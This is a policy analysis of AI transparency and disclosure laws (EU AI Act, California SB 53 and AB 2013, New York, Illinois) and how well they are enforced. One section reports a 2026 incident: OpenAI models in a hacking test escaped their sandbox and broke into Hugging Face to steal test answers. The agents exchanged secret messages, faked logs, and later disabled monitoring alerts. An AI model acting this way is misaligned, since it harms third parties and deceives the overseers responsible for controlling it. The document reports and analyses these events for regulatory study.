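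Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, can submit a simplified technical file. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office now usually supervises both the system and the model. If a provider decides that its system is not high-risk even though the Act lists its use as high-risk, it no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons in the EU database. It still has to document those reasons, and authorities can request the document, but the public can't see it.

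In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. By January 2026, Meta had declined to sign and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. None of the four was on the September list.

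The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the GPAI Code of Practice. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. A company that does not sign must show in some other adequate way that it meets the Act's requirements, but it need not produce a Model Report in the Code's format.

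### Where a known failure rate goes

Suppose a developer's tests show that its general-purpose model misreads the qualifications in 10 percent of CVs that list a foreign degree, but in only 1 percent of other CVs. A software firm builds the model into a tool for screening job applicants, and an employer buys the tool.

The developer would record the result in its model file, which the AI Office would see only on request. The result would probably not appear in a Model Report, because errors in reading CVs do not obviously create a systemic risk. The developer might have to include the result if it treated the errors as discriminatory bias, which the Code lists as a possible source of such risk.

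The software firm is already entitled to understand the model's limitations. But Annex XII does not explicitly require the figure, so the developer might send only a general warning that the model can misread foreign documents. Once the high-risk rules apply, the two companies will also need a written agreement specifying the information that the firm needs to comply.

If the firm instead converts a finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a screening tool, the Omnibus gives the firm a stronger right. The original provider must tell the firm about "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant to compliance. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which it might be able to do with a sentence in the terms of use.

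How much the employer learns depends on what the software firm knows. If one applicant in ten has a foreign degree, the tool's overall error rate is 1.9 percent, and the instructions for use could truthfully report an accuracy of about 98 percent. Article 13 also requires the firm to describe known circumstances that affect accuracy, so it would have to mention foreign degrees if it knew they had this effect. If the developer had not told the firm and the firm's own tests had missed the pattern, the employer would see only the average accuracy.

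The hiring tool's errors harm job applicants most. The employer will have to tell applicants that it uses the tool, but not how often the tool makes mistakes. Applicants could look up the tool's instructions in the public database, but the instructions would help only if the software firm had described the problem in them.

In December 2026, only the model developer's duties are in force. The employer has no right under the Act to the 10 percent figure or even the average. If the screening tool goes on sale before December 2, 2027 and its design does not change significantly, a private employer may never gain that right.

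## What California, New York and Illinois make frontier developers report

Three American states have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models. Like the EU's rules on systemic risk, these laws cover possible disasters and leave out most everyday errors. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, although some of the main duties in the Illinois law do not begin until 2028. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe their training data.

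### Who California's SB 53 covers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer's later fine-tuning counts toward the total.

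Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and still not count as large, because investment is not revenue.

Nearly everything that companies must report concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

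- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A model whose bad medical advice harmed a thousand patients one at a time would not meet this definition. Neither would the model in the earlier hiring example, which misread 10 percent of CVs with a foreign degree, and SB 53 would not require its developer to disclose that error rate.

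### What companies must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

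The law lets the company decide what its framework contains. It doesn't set a level of acceptable risk or require any specific test. But the company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't, which makes commitments that used to be voluntary enforceable.

A company can still change the promises in its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. Companies have loosened such commitments before. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

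The second public document is a transparency report, due by the time a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and give people a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

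A customer can learn from the report what the model is for and whether its developer thinks it could help cause a catastrophe. The report does not have to include an error rate for any ordinary task. A company has to report only when it makes a model available to others, so a model that only its employees use needs no report, however capable it is.

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send that version to the state automatically. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the AI Office gets a nearly unredacted report and the public may get only a summary.

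### What only the state receives

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, unless a developer gives the office written notice of another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents too.

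Incident reports are also exempt from the public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, so buyers may learn that incidents happened but not whose models were involved.

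### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A wrong statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

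Employees may know about problems that a company has not disclosed. The law prohibits frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

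Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. An engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal therefore has less protection than a colleague on that team.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the reporting rules, depending on its severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3 percent. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

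### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow California's law closely. New York initially passed a stricter version. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments in 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

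New York is still stricter than California in some respects. Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York requires companies to disclose incidents within 72 hours. The amended Act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, which could settle details the statute leaves open.

The Illinois law goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's SB 53 has no such requirement, though the state passed separate laws on AI audits in 2026. The Illinois bill also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, from the news aggregator Particle News.

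| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (state disclosures, whistleblower rules); January 1, 2028 (frameworks, audits) |
| Who has the most duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same threshold | Large frontier developers |
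| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Civil penalties, with a separate amount for later violations |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which argues that the three laws are in effect a national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A company is unlikely to write a separate framework for the other states.

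### Evidence for lawmakers

SB 53 grew out of a failed attempt to regulate AI developers more directly. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their advice as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They described their approach as "trust but verify", and Wiener used their recommendations when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025.

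*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers who regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence about risks. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims.

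In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature describes a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks" and concludes that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient. It also mentions protecting consumers and promoting competition, but the law requires almost no information that would help a customer compare two models for everyday work.

This aim differs from the one in the lemons example, where a label works by changing what buyers will pay. Under SB 53, the most important reader may be an official or legislator, and the response may be another law. Success in this sense depends on the state learning about events that ought to change its policy, whether or not customers read the developers' frameworks and reports.

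*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency as "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This argument has some merit, since a law that had named specific tests in 2025 might already need rewriting, while a company can update its framework in weeks. But a company that chooses its own tests and thresholds also largely decides what evidence the state gets.

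Critics argue that lobbying left California's SB 53 too weak even as a start. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions under pressure from the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify for whistleblower protection. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

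The case for the compromise is mainly political. Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law and that the aim had been to write one Newsom would sign. In his veto message, Newsom had argued that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models. That objection also applies to SB 53, which covers only models above a computing threshold. But Illinois adopted an audit requirement less than a year later, so the compromise did not prevent stronger rules.

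### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026, that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The break-in seemed to be exactly the kind of event lawmakers wanted to hear about. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models, one of them unreleased, were responsible.

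*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident during OpenAI's test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models found an unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They apparently did all this without explicit instructions from a human. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

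At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

| Category in SB 53 | Did the hack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), causing death or injury | No |
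| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

OpenAI had lost control of its models in the everyday sense, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured.

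The fourth category requires no injury but has several conditions, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the hack met them all. In July, it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide anything from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation with more evidence in late August, after the hearing. Mission Local reports that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deception. Someone would still have to establish that the incident showed a materially increased risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy.

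The fourth category also leaves out deception that occurs during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is too narrow to support KQED's report that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, and there is no sign that it meant to elicit an attack on another company or deception of its own staff.

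Arnold and Llerena object mainly that a company must settle difficult questions about deception and future risk before it knows whether to report, although the purpose of a report is to answer such questions. They would instead require reports of events likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior or a security failure. They add that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does. The 72-hour deadlines in those states will not help with events that fall outside that definition.

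The state might have learned something from the quarterly summaries of internal risk, but only if OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk from this use of its models and included it. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents in which their models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and according to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those either. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack.

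In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would describe the Hugging Face hack well, but it would be less useful for a model that deceived its own developer without attacking anyone else.

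*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems. He warned that such requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the protections might be necessary. The problem would be less serious if the new duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53 does, because the smallest competitors would not have to pay to comply.

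### AB 2013 and the compelled-speech case

AB 2013, California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, is aimed more directly at people choosing a model. It covers generative AI systems available to the public in California, whether or not the developer trains frontier models. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to post documentation about training data on their websites, including for systems released as far back as 2022. According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the documentation covers the sources and types of data, whether the data include personal information or intellectual property, how the developer processed the data, and any use of synthetic data.

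A list of data sources can help a buyer, such as a hospital that wants to avoid models trained on patients' personal information. But it does not show how often a model is wrong. The hiring firm in the earlier example might notice that a developer had used mostly American CVs, but it would still have to guess how that affects applicants with foreign degrees.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has sued to block AB 2013. It argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts generally give governments more room to require factual statements in commercial speech, roughly speech connected with buying and selling.

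The federal district court refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues. It found that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use when choosing between AI models, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Attorney General Bonta made the same argument to the appeals court in July 2026, writing in a brief that the law would "help consumers decide if they will use a generative AI model" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026).

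According to Lawfare, a legal publication, Judge Bernal reviewed AB 2013 more closely than courts have traditionally reviewed disclosure laws, and cautioned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. The law remains in force during the appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, CAIDP expected the court to rule before the end of 2026.

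The outcome could also affect SB 53, which is not at issue in this case. The defense of AB 2013 rests on the claim that it helps consumers compare products. A state would find it harder to make that argument for a framework on catastrophic risk, whose declared purpose is largely to inform the government and the public. But much of what companies report under SB 53 goes to officials in confidence, which courts may see as less of a burden on speech than a duty to publish.

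### Whether federal law overrides the state laws

Congress could end these state duties through preemption, in which federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Trump administration has pushed in this direction with an executive order, signed on December 11, 2025, that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

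Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In November, Singer and colleagues still described the federal government as working through the questions that SB 53 is meant to answer. The three state laws therefore stand for now, though under its own terms SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

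All three states have also prepared for a federal standard that does not expressly override their laws. A state agency can approve federal requirements that are at least roughly as strict as its own, and a developer can then choose to follow those instead. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports, while Illinois extends it to frameworks and audits. Morrison Foerster suggests that these clauses make a court less likely to find the state laws preempted by implication, since a company could satisfy both governments at once. A developer that chose the federal standard and then failed to meet it would still violate state law.

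## Whether developers comply and whether anyone checks their statements

A developer can defeat a disclosure law by publishing nothing, by publishing something too vague to use, or by publishing something false. Outsiders can often spot a missing or vague document, but they usually need evidence that only the developer has to prove that a statement is false.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, found three gaps in the rules on training data. The "specification gap" is between what a law is meant to achieve and the facts it requires developers to disclose. The "enforcement gap" is between what the law requires and what developers do, and the "impact gap" is between disclosure and any change in developers' practices. The impact gap depends on readers and markets, but the other two determine whether readers get a true and useful statement.

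### Missing disclosures

New York City has applied an AI disclosure law to many companies since July 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and tell job applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Each employer decides whether its tool does so. As in Dye's model, silence is ambiguous, because an applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such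 tool, believes the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

The city did little to check whether companies complied. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

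AI developers publish more than these employers did, but they leave out a great deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 developers on how many of 100 specified facts they disclosed. The mean score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were least open about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the models after release.

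Part of the fall probably comes from changes to the index, which added indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The scores also came out just before California's SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect, so they mostly reflect voluntary disclosure. The index measures whether companies disclose information, not whether the information is accurate.

### Vague disclosures

When AB 2013, California's training-data law, took effect in January 2026, the largest developers posted disclosures. Shen and colleagues examined three of them. OpenAI's short document lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, a list that could describe almost any large language model. Google posted a brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item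 in the law. None of the three disclosures was specific enough to guarantee protection for personal data or copyright.

In its statement, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. An admission this broad can be true yet give readers almost no information. Shen and colleagues describe a similar effect in food labeling. After American law required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting.

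Some of the vagueness comes from AB 2013 itself. Early drafts required "a description" of the datasets, but legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after objections about trade secrets and feasibility. They also let developers give a general range for the number of data points. Each company can choose its own format, whereas the EU supplies a template for its summary of training content.

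Even a thorough summary would not serve some of the purposes people have in mind for such laws. AB 2013 does not give a novelist a way to search the dataset to find out whether a developer trained on her book, nor does it give an auditor the large random sample, or the full dataset, needed to check whether the data represent the population.

Developers also have a financial reason to stay vague about their training data. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, so California would probably have to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A detailed list of training data could help copyright owners sue. American copyright law usually allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, so a developer that had unlawfully copied 100,000 registered books could owe at least $75 million. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may rationally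 prefer to risk the state penalty than a copyright suit.

These figures allow only a rough comparison. A court might count many violations of AB 2013, or order the developer to publish the missing information. A detailed list would also become much less risky for the developer to publish if courts decide that training on copyrighted works is fair use. But private lawsuits add little pressure in the meantime. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, an author would have to show that the missing disclosure, rather than the training, caused them a financial loss. Even then, they could win only a court order or restitution.

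Vague wording causes a different problem under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frontier frameworks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the model had reached that level and OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place.

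OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model, where it said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work toward a goal for a long time without human help. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it was interpreting its own promise just as the promise became inconvenient, and outsiders had no independent standard to hold it to. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, so a group that suspects a breach can do little more than publicize it.

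### False disclosures

Supporters of AI disclosure often cite nutrition labels as a model. These labels are clear and standardized, but American regulators have rarely checked them. Shen and colleagues report that when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994, 48 percent of products were mislabeled for vitamins A and C. Yet the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which oversees labels on meat and poultry, gave up trying to verify labels by random sampling.

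So many labels were wrong that an inspector who tested five products at random would have had a 96 percent chance of catching at least one error. Correcting errors was harder, because the market had hundreds of thousands of claims. Federal law does not let consumers sue over a false label, but it lets competitors sue. Shen and colleagues give the example of POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company that sued Coca-Cola over a drink containing very little pomegranate. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that POM could sue, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola. Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the suit successful. The Federal Trade Commission was meanwhile pursuing POM over the company's health claims.

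Checking a vitamin figure requires only the food and a laboratory. Some statements about AI are similar, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Suppose a developer reports that its model misreads 1 percent of CVs, but the true rate is 3 percent. A skeptical customer could run 500 CVs through the model and reject the claim if the model misread ten or more. This test would detect the false claim about 93 percent of the time, and would wrongly reject an accurate claim of 1 percent only about 3 percent of the time.

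The same method works for rarer failures but requires many more tests. The customer would need about 50,000 tests to distinguish one failure in 10,000 uses from three in 10,000 with equal confidence. The developer also has to offer the customer the same version of the model that the developer tested.

Statements about how a developer built or supervised a model are much harder to check from outside:

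| Developer's statement | What someone with access only to the model can do |
|---|---|
| The model makes errors on 1 percent of a published test | Repeat the test |
| The training data did not include a certain book | Look for signs that the model memorized it, which may be inconclusive |
| The training data contain no personal information | Disprove the claim if the model reveals some, but never confirm it |
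| People consented to the use of their data | Nothing |
| The company paid its data workers fairly | Nothing |
| Staff monitored the model throughout its training | Nothing |

Checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular book is difficult. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorize a text without reproducing it, so failing to extract the book does not show that the developer left it out. They also cite research in which models completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data, so a matching passage does not prove that the developer used the book. Authors could plant unique strings of text, called canaries, in their work before publishing it and later check whether a model recognizes them. This would not help with books already in print, and developers may learn to filter the canaries out.

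California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns statements of the kind in the last row. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16, 2026, four months after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies.

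According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These allegations are unproved. The gap does not by itself establish deception, because some incidents may have been minor and, as the Hugging Face case showed, SB 53 does not require developers to report every loss of control.

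OpenAI has rejected the state's account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also said that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports.

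According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control of the models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A company in that position can make a false statement about its monitoring without knowing it. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, so the state would have to show what OpenAI's staff knew, or should have known, at the time. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

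The state is asking for $2,500 per defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, while SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Even 1,000 violations by each of the two defendants would total only $5 million, a small sum for OpenAI. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it develops models, which could cost the company far more.

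Boone reports that Bonta's case also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, citing the company's October announcement that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Courts should be able to consider such evidence, but other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Copyright suits likewise give developers a reason to disclose less about their training data. A state could reduce this incentive by treating problems that a company reports promptly and voluntarily more leniently than problems it conceals.

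### What government agencies can check

SB 53 gives officials no routine way to test whether companies follow their frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI case has broadly followed this pattern. The state served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, more than two months after the break-in became public. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

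Even with money and legal powers, agencies would need people who understand the technology. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a study of four common proposals for regulating AI, argues that disclosure works only if agencies have the expertise and capacity to identify and verify the relevant information. Some proposals may also demand information that nobody can collect. The study warns that rules written without regard to feasibility may amount to "window dressing" or even backfire.

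Shen and colleagues are similarly doubtful. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture employ many expert scientists and still found it too costly to verify large numbers of labels, while government agencies have few AI experts. Those experts can also leave for the companies they might otherwise check. *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues' study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that one contributor now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports, and another at Anthropic. A member of the study's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

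Agencies can still do the simpler checks. An official can see that a company has failed to file a form without understanding machine learning, as long as the law says who must file, where and by when. California's privacy agency has taken action against data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for failing to register and pay an annual fee. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website for AI disclosures, which would make missing and vague entries easier to spot. They also want legislators to put one agency in charge, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the harm.

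An agency could also check cheaply for some false statements by choosing a few published test results at random each year and paying a laboratory to repeat them. If a developer had falsified one result in ten, a random check of 20 results would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one false one. Rechecking would be less useful for claims about training data or monitoring, because checking those requires access to the company's records. For such claims, Shen and colleagues advise legislators not to demand disclosures that are impossible to verify unless they also create a process to support verification.

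The European Commission has one advantage over California, the power to demand a provider's documents and access to its model. But it prefers to begin with technical discussions, which may fix a problem without leaving any public record, so buyers cannot treat the absence of a fine as evidence that a provider complies.

### Independent auditors and who pays them

Independent audits are the main proposal for checking what agencies cannot check themselves. Two California laws passed in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a framework for AI audits with state-recognized verification organizations. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. But the governor's office describes the laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits and assessments, as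 CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

A third California law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits for companies that operate companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. WilmerHale notes that children who suffer actual harm from a violation, or parents acting for them, can sue. Injured families can therefore act when the state doesn't, an option SB 53 does not offer.

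An audit's findings depend on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between auditors who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, those who can also inspect its internal workings, and those who can see the developer's documents, code and data. An auditor with only the first kind of access could repeat a published test but could not find out whether staff had monitored the model.

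The records that investigators have requested from OpenAI suggest what a thorough audit would require. In August 2026, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) asked for all materials on earlier intrusions by the company's models, its safety procedures for evaluations, and concerns or complaints about safeguards. It also asked for any notes that models had apparently left for future versions of themselves. An auditor could read this sensitive material under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the conclusions.

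Who pays the auditor matters as much as what the auditor can access. Under Local Law 144, employers commission their own audits, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire their own auditors. A company that chooses its auditor can replace one who reports too many problems.

Bond ratings offer a natural experiment on this conflict of interest. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's was charging issuers. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

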